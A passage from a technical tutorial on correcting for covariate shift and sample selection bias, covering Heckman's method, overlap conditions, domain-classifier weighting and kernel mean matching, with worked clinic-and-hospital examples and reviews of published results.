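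x·β + ρσ · φ(z·γ)/Φ(z·γ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of z·γ, which equals the probability of working. The fraction φ/Φ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the average value of v among women who work. It is large when few women with the same characteristics work, because those who do must have unusually high values of v. If ρ is zero, the extra term disappears and ordinary regression is enough.

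Suppose that every group of women would earn $20 an hour on average if all of them worked, that σ is $4, and that ρ is 0.5. Young children reduce the share of women who work but have no effect on the wage that employers offer:

| Young children | Share who work | Inverse Mills ratio | Average wage of those who work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.195 | $20.39 |
| One | 50% | 0.798 | $21.60 |
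| Three | 10% | 1.755 | $23.51 |

In an ordinary regression on working women, children would appear to raise wages. Weighting the three groups to their population shares would not help, since any weighted average of their mean wages lies between $20.39 and $23.51, all above the correct $20. Heckman's method first fits a probit model of who works to all the women, including those with no wage, and calculates the inverse Mills ratio for each one. It then regresses the observed wages on x and this ratio. In the example, plotting the three average wages against the ratio gives a straight line with slope ρσ = 2 and intercept 20, the correct average wage.

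The calculation depends on the assumption that children affect whether a woman works but not what she could earn. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without a variable that satisfies it, the researcher can separate selection from a direct effect on wages only through the curvature of the inverse Mills ratio, which is slight. As the share who work rises from 10% to 50%, the ratio falls by almost 1 but never departs from a straight line in z·γ by more than about 0.03. The added term is then nearly a linear combination of the other inputs, and the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviews simulation studies and strongly recommends checking for this problem before choosing an estimator. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of the method's use in criminology, also stresses the need for an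 excluded variable and lists applying the method to yes-or-no outcomes as a common mistake.

The correction also depends on normality, because the values 0.195, 0.798 and 1.755 come from the normal curve. Another distribution would give different values, and in most applications researchers have no direct evidence about the distributions of u and v. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* shows in simulations that when the added term is nearly a combination of the other inputs, non-normal errors can cause maximum likelihood methods to falsely indicate severe selection bias. Heckman's method replaces the assumption that selection depends only on recorded inputs with assumptions about an excluded variable and the error distribution. A good excluded variable can make this reasonable for a linear regression, but the method does not produce weights for training an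 arbitrary classifier.

### The dispute over weighting regressions

Leading researchers in economics make conflicting choices about whether to use survey weights in regressions, and often give little or no reason, according to Solon and colleagues. Solon and colleagues see no controversy in using weights to describe a population, for example to estimate its poverty rate. The difficulty arises when the aim is to estimate a causal effect.

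Weights are necessary if selection depends on the outcome even among people with the same values of the explanatory variables. For example, a researcher who studies how people choose between driving and taking the bus may interview drivers at the parking lot and passengers at the station. Selection then depends on the outcome, and an unweighted analysis will generally be wrong however large the sample. If selection depends only on variables in the regression and the regression is well-specified, the weights are unnecessary and may reduce precision, as with the cubic.

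Some economists also use weights to estimate the average effect across a population when the effect differs between groups. Solon and colleagues show that this generally fails. Suppose that half the population is urban, that a policy variable has an effect of 2 in cities and 1 in the countryside, and that its variance is four times as large in cities. The average effect is 1.5. A regression that estimates a single effect is influenced more by the places where the variable varies most, so even with correct population weights it gives 1.8. An unweighted regression on a sample that is only 20% urban would happen to give 1.5. Solon and colleagues advise modelling how the effect differs between groups and reporting weighted and unweighted results side by side, because a large gap is a warning sign that the model is wrong or that the researcher has misunderstood the sampling.

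Much of this dispute does not apply to prediction. Solon and colleagues agree that the weighted regression estimates the best-fitting line for the population. An analyst who wants accurate predictions in the target population needs that line, whether or not its slope equals an average causal effect.

### Predictions for a separate population

Sometimes the source is not part of the target. In *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) train a model on students in Flanders, who took a financial literacy test, and use it to predict scores for students in Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium. They pool the two samples, estimate each student's probability of being Flemish, and weight each Flemish student by the odds of being Walloon. The odds replace the inverse probability because the target is now the Walloon sample instead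 of the whole pool. If the clinic and the hospital each supplied 1,000 records, the pool would contain 20 clinic patients and 500 hospital patients aged 65 or over, and the odds of 500 to 20 would again give a weight of 25.

Weighting made little difference in the Belgian study, and Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest that the covariate shift may have been small. They also note that predicting an individual's score requires no weights if the model of scores given student characteristics is accurate, and their own model, based on many regression trees, was flexible. Because they had no Walloon scores, they could not check whether students with the same characteristics would score alike in both regions.

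Instead of modelling selection, Lang and colleagues match every target input to its nearest source input and weight each source example by the number of matches it receives, multiplied by the ratio of source to target sample size. This resembles post-stratification with a separate cell for each source example. Their convergence proof for the basic version requires the squared distance to the nearest neighbour to shrink faster than 1/n, which generally limits the proof to a single continuous input. The method still produces weights when overlap fails. If the clinic had no patients aged 65 or over, the method would match half of the hospital's patients to the clinic's oldest remaining patients, and the weights alone would not show that the matches were poor.

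## Checking that training data cover the deployment inputs

Weighting changes how much each source example counts, but it cannot supply examples that the source lacks. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the source covers the target before estimating weights. Stronger forms of coverage justify stronger conclusions.

### Three strengths of overlap

The weakest condition, which is used to derive the method, is that every region of inputs that occurs in the target has positive probability in the source. With exact weights, the weighted average loss then converges to the target risk as the sample grows, but an accurate estimate may require a very large sample. For example, a clinic where 2% of patients are 65 or over meets the condition, but a sample of 100 of its patients has a 13% chance of including nobody that old. In that case, the estimated hospital error rate would be near 4% instead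 of 19%.

A stronger condition is that w(x) has a finite second moment, meaning that the average of w(x)² over the source is finite. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most this second moment divided by n. The typical error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the usual confidence intervals work in large samples. In the age example, the second moment is 0.80 × 0.25² + 0.18 × 1.67² + 0.02 × 25², or about 13.

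The strongest condition is that w(x) never exceeds some number B. Every model's target error is then at most B times its source error. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses this bound. In the age example B is 25, so a model with a source error of 0.2% has a target error of at most 5%. The bound is useless for the clinic's first model, because 25 × 6.4% is more than 100%.

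Normal distributions show how the conditions come apart. Suppose that source inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Target distribution | Largest weight | Second moment of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | Unbounded | 2.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | Unbounded | Infinite |

Every target input is possible under the source in all three rows. In the last row, though, extreme inputs are so much more likely under the target than under the source that the weighted average can have infinite variance at any sample size.

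### When the source has no older patients

Suppose again that the clinic sees nobody aged 65 or over, and that 82% of its patients are under 40 and 18% are 40 to 64. The weighted error rate is then 4%, as before. The model's error rate on the older half of the hospital's patients could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be between 4% and 54%. More clinic data would not narrow this range. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) note in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that without sufficient support in the source, the target risk may be impossible to estimate consistently unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

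An analyst who knew the true weights could detect the problem. The weights are 0.20/0.82 = 0.24 and 0.30/0.18 = 1.67, and they average 0.5 over the clinic's patients instead of 1. The shortfall equals the share of the target that the source misses. But an analyst who has to estimate the weights usually scales them to average 1. This doubles both weights and gives an error rate of 8%, which is correct for hospital patients under 65 but looks like an ordinary estimate for the whole hospital.

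If the source misses only 1% of the target, the missing cases can add at most 1 percentage point to the error rate. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) treats the target probability outside the source's support as a separate quantity and assumes that it is small. An analyst can read this quantity off a table when age is the only input, but with many inputs almost every case is unique, and it is much less clear what counts as covered.

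### Interleaved points

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the covariate shift assumption can hold without helping the learner. For example, the inputs may be evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The available models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 at or above it.

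Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both populations, so no input has two different label distributions. The two input distributions are also very close by Ben-David and colleagues' measure, which compares the probabilities of intervals. With 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points, no interval's probability differs between the two distributions by more than 0.1 percentage points. Yet the threshold classifier that labels every source point correctly predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong on essentially the whole target.

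If the source data do not cover the target inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 50% on them. Suppose the target labels could be either all 1 or all 0. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift and produce the same labelled source sample and the same unlabelled target sample. Whatever an algorithm predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

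The source and target do not overlap in this example, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving each missing point a very small source probability restores overlap and changes nothing else. Suppose the source gives the target's points a combined probability of one in a million. The source then covers the target and the weighted estimate is unbiased, but a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing any of those points. The second moment of the weights is about a million. The example is therefore strong evidence against relying on the weakest form of overlap, but not against weighting when the weights are moderate.

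### The same training data, opposite results

Ben-David and colleagues also construct two tasks that look the same to the learner, although reweighting corrects the predictions in one and ruins them in the other. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the source inputs above 0.9. With weights, source inputs below 0.9 count for nothing because the target has no inputs there, and the best threshold moves to 1.

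| | No weights (threshold 0.7) | Weights (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 10% | 20% |
| Target error if target labels are all 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Target error if target labels are all 0 | 0% | 100% |

As described, the task in the last row violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in a proof by alternating the points above 0.9 between the source (odd points) and the target (even points). Both tasks then satisfy covariate shift. The exact weights would be zero at every source point, so useful weights have to come from a method that treats neighbouring points as alike, for example by matching the probabilities of intervals. Such a method helps if the even points have the same labels as their neighbours and hurts if they have the opposite labels.

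Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in their setting. If the input distributions are close by their measure and some available model does well on both populations, ordinary training succeeds whether or not covariate shift holds. Their conclusion is fair for inputs that hardly ever recur, such as a patient's exact results on 50 laboratory tests. A fixed label rule at each exact input then reveals little about new patients unless similar patients also have similar disease rates. This problem does not arise in the age example because each group contains many patients from both places. An analyst with detailed inputs therefore relies on the label rule being somewhat smooth as well as fixed.

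### How many examples are enough

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that learning can need very large samples even when no weight exceeds 2. In its example, half of the possible inputs have label 0 and half label 1, with no pattern to the split. The source covers both halves equally and the target covers only one, so the learner only has to decide whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1.

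A single target label would settle the matter. Without one, the learner has to find an input that occurs in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. In the form of the theorem given by *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the two samples together must contain at least

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

inputs, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε is the acceptable target error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ε and δ both 0.1, this comes to about 812,000 for 40 yes-or-no inputs and about 830 million for 60.

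Ben-David and Urner also prove that a method can succeed when most of this large sample consists of unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. The method divides the input space into small boxes, discards source examples in boxes that contain no target inputs, and trains on the rest. It requires, among other things, that inputs closer together than some margin have the same label. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the flexibility of the model class rather than on N, but the number of unlabelled ones still grows with the number of boxes. If each input variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, there are 225 boxes for two variables and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

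Pagnoni and colleagues object that the construction is hard even without a shift, because the labels have no pattern and the source task can be learned only by memorizing every input. They prove that a class of models learnable from a reasonable number of examples remains learnable from a reasonable number under the shift when w(x) is at most B, because the learner can aim for a source error B times lower.

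Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions. The models in Ben-David and Urner's theorem predict the same label for every input, which suits the target but not the source, while Pagnoni and colleagues assume that the models can learn the source's label rule. The second result is somewhat reassuring if an analyst's model already has a very low source error, but it is less useful when B is as large as 25 or when label noise keeps the source error well above zero.

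### Why more inputs make overlap harder

An analyst can sometimes restore a fixed label rule by adding inputs, such as smoking or English proficiency, but each new input gives source and target another way to differ. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017, published in 2021) analyzes how demanding the overlap assumption becomes as analysts add inputs. The paper compares treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to source and target.

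Pool equal numbers of source and target cases, and let e(x) be the probability that a case with input x came from the target. Strict overlap means that e(x) always lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Since e(x) = w(x)/(1 + w(x)), this is the same as bounding the density ratio, also called the likelihood ratio:

η/(1 − η) ≤ w(x) ≤ (1 − η)/η

For η = 0.1, the weights must lie between 1/9 and 9. The clinic and hospital fail this test because the oldest group has a weight of 25, which corresponds to an e(x) of 96%.

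Strict overlap limits the accuracy of a domain classifier, which guesses whether a case came from the source or the target. The best possible guess is right with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is larger, and under strict overlap neither exceeds 1 − η. If a classifier reliably achieves more than 90% accuracy on new cases, strict overlap with η = 0.1 is therefore false. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that strict overlap holds. For example, the best classifier based on age group is right only 80% of the time, even though the largest weight is 25.

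Another consequence concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(x) over the target. It measures how much information the inputs carry about which population a case came from, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For equal-sized groups, strict overlap caps it at

(1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η)

which is 0.8 × log 9 = 1.76 nats for η = 0.1. The cap is the same for 5 inputs or 5,000, but the divergence itself grows as inputs are added. If the inputs are independent within each population, their contributions simply add up. A symptom that 50% of clinic patients and 60% of hospital patients have contributes about 0.02 nats, so at most 87 such symptoms fit under the cap.

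The cap is loose because it limits only an average. A patient with 13 of these symptoms has a weight of 1.2¹³ = 10.7, which is above 9. Strict overlap is also a stronger condition than weighting needs, because very small weights are harmless. But if we require only that w(x) stay below 9, the cap rises only to log 9, or 2.2 nats, which allows 109 symptoms instead of 87.

D'Amour and colleagues derive a similar limit on the average difference between source and target means. For independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 2.67/√p, where p is the number of inputs. That is 0.27 for 100 inputs and 0.027 for 10,000. This limit does not apply to highly correlated inputs because they largely repeat the same information.

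### When a few summaries are enough

These limits matter less if only a few features distinguish the two populations. In the age example, adding a hundred more measurements would not change the weights. More generally, D'Amour and colleagues show that if some summary of the inputs captures everything that distinguishes the populations, strict overlap in that summary guarantees strict overlap in the full inputs. The summary could be a short list of variables or an estimate of each case's hidden class.

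Assumptions about the outcome can also reduce the number of features that need to overlap. Suppose two hospitals use different scanners, and every image reveals which scanner produced it, so the distributions of full images do not overlap. If disease depends only on anatomical features that both scanners show, the analyst needs overlap only in those features. However, the analyst has to know which features they are.

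Johansson and colleagues give an example where labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot show which model will work on the target. Two measurements range from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each measurement has the same distribution in both populations, so comparing them one at a time reveals no difference. A model that uses only the second measurement is always right, but a model that predicts 1 when the first is negative is right on every source case and wrong on every target case. Methods that learn a summary of the inputs by making source and target look alike can therefore choose the wrong model.

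### Testing for a lack of overlap

The usual check is to estimate e(x) and look for values near 0 or 1, but a poor classifier can miss gaps in overlap and an overfitted one can show gaps that don't exist. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, offer a test that remains valid however poor the classifier is. The analyst trains a domain classifier on half of the data, scores the other half, and measures how far apart the two groups' scores are. The result is an upper confidence limit on η, which they call an O-value. A small O-value is strong evidence against overlap, but a large one does not show that overlap holds.

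Lei and colleagues applied the test to a well-known job training study with 185 participants. When they compared the participants with the study's own randomized control group, the O-value was 0.483, which gives no sign of a problem. When they used 15,992 people from a general population survey instead, it fell to 0.003. Part of this drop reflects the unequal group sizes, but they estimate that the imbalance also reduces statistical efficiency by 77% relative to a randomized trial. Restricting the survey group to 429 people raised the O-value to 0.143 and cut the estimated loss to 53%.

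### Remedies and their costs

Researchers who estimate treatment effects often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping cases with e(x) near 0 or 1. Crump and colleagues proposed in 2009 to choose the cut-offs that minimize the variance of the estimate on the remaining sample, as *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) describes. A popular rule of thumb, which *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) credits to them, keeps cases with e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator when overlap is as poor as in the job training data.

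Trimming changes the target population. In the age example, the rule of thumb drops everyone aged 65 or over, and the estimated error rate becomes 8%. This estimate is more precise than the one for the whole hospital, but it leaves out the half of patients on whom the model does worst. With many inputs, trimming can remove almost everyone. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of pooled cases that remain is at most the best domain classifier's error rate divided by the cut-off. If that classifier is 99% accurate, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of cases have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (2017) points out that the cut-off also applies to estimated probabilities, so noise in those estimates can be mistaken for a real gap.

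Collecting labels for the patients missing from the training data lets the hospital still estimate the error rate for all its patients. If it confirmed the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients aged 65 or over, it could estimate the model's 30% error rate on them with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Because they are half of the hospital's patients, this adds only about 2.3 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. Without any labels, the overall rate could lie anywhere in a 50-point range. Collecting labels is usually the best remedy if the hospital can afford the tests and wait for the results.

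An analyst who cannot get new labels can report a range instead. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) separates the quantity of interest into a part from the region with good overlap and a part from the rest, which makes the uncertainty about the second part explicit. If the hospital's doctors are confident that the model misdiagnoses between 20 and 50% of the oldest patients, and they are right, the overall error rate is between 14 and 29%.

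The hospital could also use the model only for patients under 65 and leave the others to its doctors. The 8% error rate would then be correct for the patients the model is used on. However, the model would handle half as many patients, and the hospital would need a rule for recognizing uncovered cases as they arrive. This is easy with age, but for images or long medical records the rule would depend on an uncertain estimate of e(x).

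Minimax predictors give less confident predictions where source data are scarce. Liu and Ziebart's 2014 predictor minimizes the target loss under the worst label rule consistent with averages measured in the source. For a yes-or-no label, it multiplies a fitted score by S(x)/T(x), the inverse of the usual weight, to get the log-odds of the prediction. A score of 3 means a probability of 95% where the two populations are equally dense. For the hospital's oldest patients the ratio is 0.04, and the same score gives 53%. With no source data at all, the prediction is 50%. This avoids confident mistakes, but the predictions give the doctors almost no information about half of their patients. Segovia-Martín and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that weights both source and target cases, so it need not rely on either ratio where that ratio is very large.

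Finally, the analyst can extrapolate. If the risk of disease follows the same curve after 64 as before, a correct model of that curve can predict an 80-year-old's risk even though the training data include nobody over 64. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* notes that assumptions of this kind bypass the need for overlap. The analyst cannot tell from the clinic's data whether the curve continues, so even a few dozen labels from older patients would be a valuable check.

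## Estimating weights with a classifier or by kernel mean matching

Often the analyst cannot model how the training data were selected and has only source inputs and target inputs. The obvious way to get weights is to estimate the two densities separately and divide the target density by the source density. Shimodaira did this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed input and adds them up.

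### Dividing one density estimate by another

The quotient is very sensitive to errors in the denominator, as inverse selection probabilities are. The oldest group makes up 50% of the target and 2% of the source, so its weight is 25. Overestimating its target share by one percentage point raises the weight to 25.5, while underestimating its source share by one point doubles the weight to 50. The largest weights belong to inputs that are rare in the source, where the analyst has the least data for estimating the denominator.

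The same happens with continuous inputs. Suppose the source is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst estimates it as 0.9. At three standard deviations from the mean, the estimated source density is too low and the weight is 2.6 times too large. At four standard deviations, it is 5.9 times too large.

Estimating both densities can also be unnecessary. If the clinic and the hospital recorded 50 laboratory tests as well as age, the joint density of these measurements would be very hard to estimate, even though the weights depend only on age. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006) call it overkill to estimate two distributions just to obtain their ratio.

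### Turning a domain classifier into weights

A domain classifier estimates the ratio without estimating either density. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2007), in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*, brought this approach to covariate shift. The analyst pools n_S source inputs with n_T target inputs and trains a classifier to predict which set each input came from. In the pool, Bayes' rule gives

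P(target | x) = n_T · T(x) / (n_S · S(x) + n_T · T(x))

P(source | x) = n_S · S(x) / (n_S · S(x) + n_T · T(x))

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the odds of target, which equal (n_T/n_S) · w(x). Therefore

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(target | x) / P(source | x)

With 1,000 records from each place, the age example gives:

| Age group | Clinic records | Hospital records | Probability of target | Weight |
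|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 800 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 40 to 64 | 180 | 300 | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 65 or over | 20 | 500 | 0.9615 | 25 |

If the hospital supplied only 100 records, 50 of them would be from the oldest group. The probability that a record in this group comes from the target would fall to 50/70 = 0.714 and the odds to 2.5, but multiplying the odds by 1,000/100 gives 25 again.

The analyst still has to choose a suitable classifier. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a linear function of the inputs, so the estimated weight is monotonic in each input. In the earlier example with the cubic, the true ratio has a peak. A logistic regression on x alone cannot reproduce it, but one that also includes x² can.

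Bickel and colleagues originally fitted the domain classifier and the prediction model in a single optimization. In *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions*, Bickel (2009) found that fitting them one after the other reduces accuracy only slightly. The two-step version also works with any learning method that accepts weights.

### Calibration and overconfident classifiers

The formula needs accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses about which sample a record came from. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 96% of the records given a 96% probability of being from the target are from the target. Errors change the weight most when the probability is near 1. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9615 raises the weight from 25 to 49, while 0.22 instead of 0.20 raises it only from 0.25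 to 0.28.

Flexible models are often overconfident. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be. Its accuracy is still 80%, because every probability stays on the same side of one half. But each weight is the square of the correct one, so the oldest group's weight is 625 instead of 25. After the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, this group has 96% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the estimated hospital error rate is 29% instead of 19%.

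Before rescaling, these weights average 13 over the clinic's patients instead of 1, as correct weights would, so the analyst should check the average first. The analyst can correct the probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to held-out records, with the classifier's log-odds as the only input. Here the fitted slope would be about 0.5, which undoes the doubling of the log-odds.

The log-likelihood of held-out records is a better criterion for choosing between domain classifiers than calibration alone, because it penalizes both overconfidence and a failure to distinguish the source from the target. When the source and target samples are the same size, a classifier that gives every record a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but all its weights are 1. Bickel recommends tuning the domain classifier by held-out log-likelihood, which requires no target labels.

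### Cross-fitting and near-perfect separation

A classifier that has memorized its training records gives every source record a near-zero probability of being from the target, and so a weight near 0. Cross-fitting avoids this by weighting each source record with a classifier that was not trained on it. The analyst splits the source and target inputs into, say, five parts, trains the domain classifier on four, uses it to weight the source records in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once.

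Sometimes a classifier separates the source and target sets almost perfectly, even on new records. The cause may be a trivial difference, such as the format of a patient number, which the analyst can remove if it is unrelated to the label. Otherwise, overlap is poor, and better calibration will not fix it. Nearly all the weight goes to a few source records that resemble the target, so weighted estimates can be very noisy. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) associates this risk with high-dimensional inputs.

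Penalizing large coefficients in the domain classifier makes the weights more equal but adds some bias. Clipping the weights is also common. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), which concerns anomaly detection, obtains weights from a classifier such as a random forest and clips them at the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the percentiles came from the clinic's records alone, this rule would cut the oldest group's weight from 25 to 1.67, because that group is only 2% of the records.

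### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching (KMM), which Huang and colleagues introduced, chooses weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs on average, without using densities or a classifier. If the only feature is age, the weighted average age of the clinic's patients should equal the average age of the hospital's. But two populations can have the same average age and different age distributions, so KMM matches the averages of many features at once.

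A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Each such kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features Φ(x) whose inner products give the similarities, k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. The average of Φ(x) over a distribution is its mean embedding. For a universal kernel, such as the Gaussian on a bounded region, different distributions have different mean embeddings. If overlap also holds, the density ratio is the only weighting of the training distribution that makes its mean embedding equal to that of the test distribution.

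With finite samples of source inputs xᵢ and target inputs zⱼ, KMM looks for weights βᵢ that minimize the squared distance between two averages:

‖ (1/n_S) · Σᵢ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_T) · Σⱼ Φ(zⱼ) ‖²

Expanding the square turns every product of features into a kernel value:

(1/n_S²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ βⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(n_S n_T)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + a constant

The analyst therefore never has to compute the features. Let K be the matrix of similarities between source inputs, and let κᵢ = (n_S/n_T) · Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ), which is large when source input i resembles many target inputs. Dropping the constant and multiplying by n_S²/2 gives the quadratic program

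minimize ½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |Σᵢ βᵢ − n_S| ≤ n_S · ε

The κ term increases the weights of source inputs that resemble the target, and the K term penalises large weights on source inputs that resemble one another. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the minimum.

### The bound and the tolerance

The bound B limits the influence of any one example. The tolerance ε lets the average weight differ slightly from 1, because even the correct weights may not average exactly 1 in a finite sample. For 1,000 clinic patients, the average of the correct weights has a standard deviation of about 0.11.

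The age example shows what the two settings do. Let the kernel be 1 for two patients in the same age group and 0 otherwise. The mean embeddings are then just the lists of age shares, and without a binding constraint KMM returns the exact weights. With B = 10 and an average weight of 1, the oldest group can carry at most 0.02 × 10 = 20% of the total weight. It needs 50% to match the hospital, so the match fails:

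| | No binding bound | B = 10, ε = 0 | B = 10, ε = 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, under 40 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Weight, 40 to 64 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Weight, 65 or over | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Average weight | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Estimated hospital error rate | 19% | 12.3% | 14.3% |

The values in the last row are divided by the average weight. With ε = 0, the weight that the oldest group cannot receive goes to the two younger groups, but with a loose tolerance, the total weight is lower by that amount.

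Huang and colleagues derive a tolerance ε of order B/√n_S from sampling variation. In their experiments they set B = 1000 and ε = (√n_S − 1)/√n_S, which for 1,000 examples allows an average weight from 0.03 to 1.97. Such a loose constraint rarely matters, and Bickel found that setting ε to zero did not change performance.

They also show that, with the correct weights, the distance between the two sample averages is at most proportional to √(B²/n_S + 1/n_T), whatever the number of inputs. Raising the largest weight, B, from 1 to 25 therefore requires 625 times as many source examples to keep the first term the same. The result does not guarantee that KMM finds weights close to the correct ones. However, *Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching*, a 2009 chapter that extends the work, shows that if the expected loss is a smooth enough function of the inputs, matching the averages gives a nearly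 unbiased estimate of the target risk even when individual weights are wrong.

### Why the kernel is hard to tune

The quadratic program solves for n_S separate weights, one for each source example. It gives no formula for the weight of a new input, so the analyst cannot fit the weights on one part of the data and score them on another. The analyst also cannot choose a kernel by comparing the minimized distances, because each kernel defines its own distance.

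If σ is very small, no two inputs count as similar and the weights come out nearly equal. If σ is very large, all inputs count as similar and widely different weights match the averages about equally well. The chapter sets σ to the value used in the prediction model or, for one group of experiments, to the median distance between inputs, and calls the best choice an open question. *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* (2025) notes that kernels are still hard to compare without strong knowledge of the subject, and that the effect of a Gaussian kernel's width changes if the analyst transforms an input, such as by taking the logarithm of income.

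Bickel partly solves this problem by showing that KMM closely resembles a support vector machine trained to separate source from target. The machine's decision function can score new inputs, so the analyst can tune the kernel by cross-validation. The comparison also shows that KMM gives a source example a weight of 0 or B unless the example lies exactly on the decision boundary. KMM can therefore drop some examples altogether, unlike logistic regression, whose weights vary smoothly and never reach zero.

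### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues first tested KMM on the straight line and the cubic. Over 100 trials, KMM gave a lower average error than weighting by the true density ratio. They then ran 23 experiments on standard data sets with deliberately biased training samples. In some experiments the bias depended on the label, which violates covariate shift. KMM beat unweighted training in all 23 and was the most accurate of three methods in 13, even though one of the other two used the true selection probabilities.

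The unweighted models seem to have been unusually poor, judging by their errors. The regression errors are squared errors divided by the variance of the test labels, so always predicting the average test label would score 1. On cpu-act, a data set of computer activity, the unweighted model scored 10 and the KMM model scored 1.9, so both did worse than that constant prediction.

The 2009 chapter repeated the exercise but chose the kernel width and the strength of regularization by tenfold cross-validation. Most of the advantage disappeared:

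| Data set | 2006, unweighted | 2006, KMM | 2009, unweighted | 2009, KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cpu-act | 10 | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| cpu-small | 9 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Bank32nh | 23 | 19 | 0.523 | 0.555 |
| California housing | 2.29 | 1.24 | 0.694 | 0.728 |

Better tuning reduced the error far more than weighting did, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different biased samples. Across the chapter's 18 experiments, KMM had a lower error than unweighted training in 7, a higher error in 8 and the same error in 3. Some of these differences are within the noise. One of the clearer increases was on the Haberman data with a bias that depended only on the inputs, where the error rate rose from 26.6% to 33%. Weighting with the true selection probabilities also raised the error, to 31.8%, so poor estimation of the weights cannot fully explain the increase.

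The chapter attributes the uniformly good results of 2006 to settings that made the models too simple. A test on 699 breast cancer cases supports this. When strong regularization forced a support vector machine to draw a very smooth boundary, weighting reduced the error dramatically. At intermediate settings, which were also the most accurate, KMM had no consistent effect and often slightly increased the error. The chapter concludes that weighting can still help a well-tuned model but is not guaranteed to, and it leaves open which properties of the data make weighting help.

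Results on gene expression data were also mixed. On 102 prostate samples with a selection bias that depended on the label, KMM cut the error rate from 40% to 8.3%. In four other tests, the training and test data came from different studies, so the shift occurred naturally. KMM reduced the error in two of these tests (from 8.6% to 5.2% and from 26% to 17%), left it unchanged in one, and raised it from 3% to 9% in the other.

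### Choosing between the two

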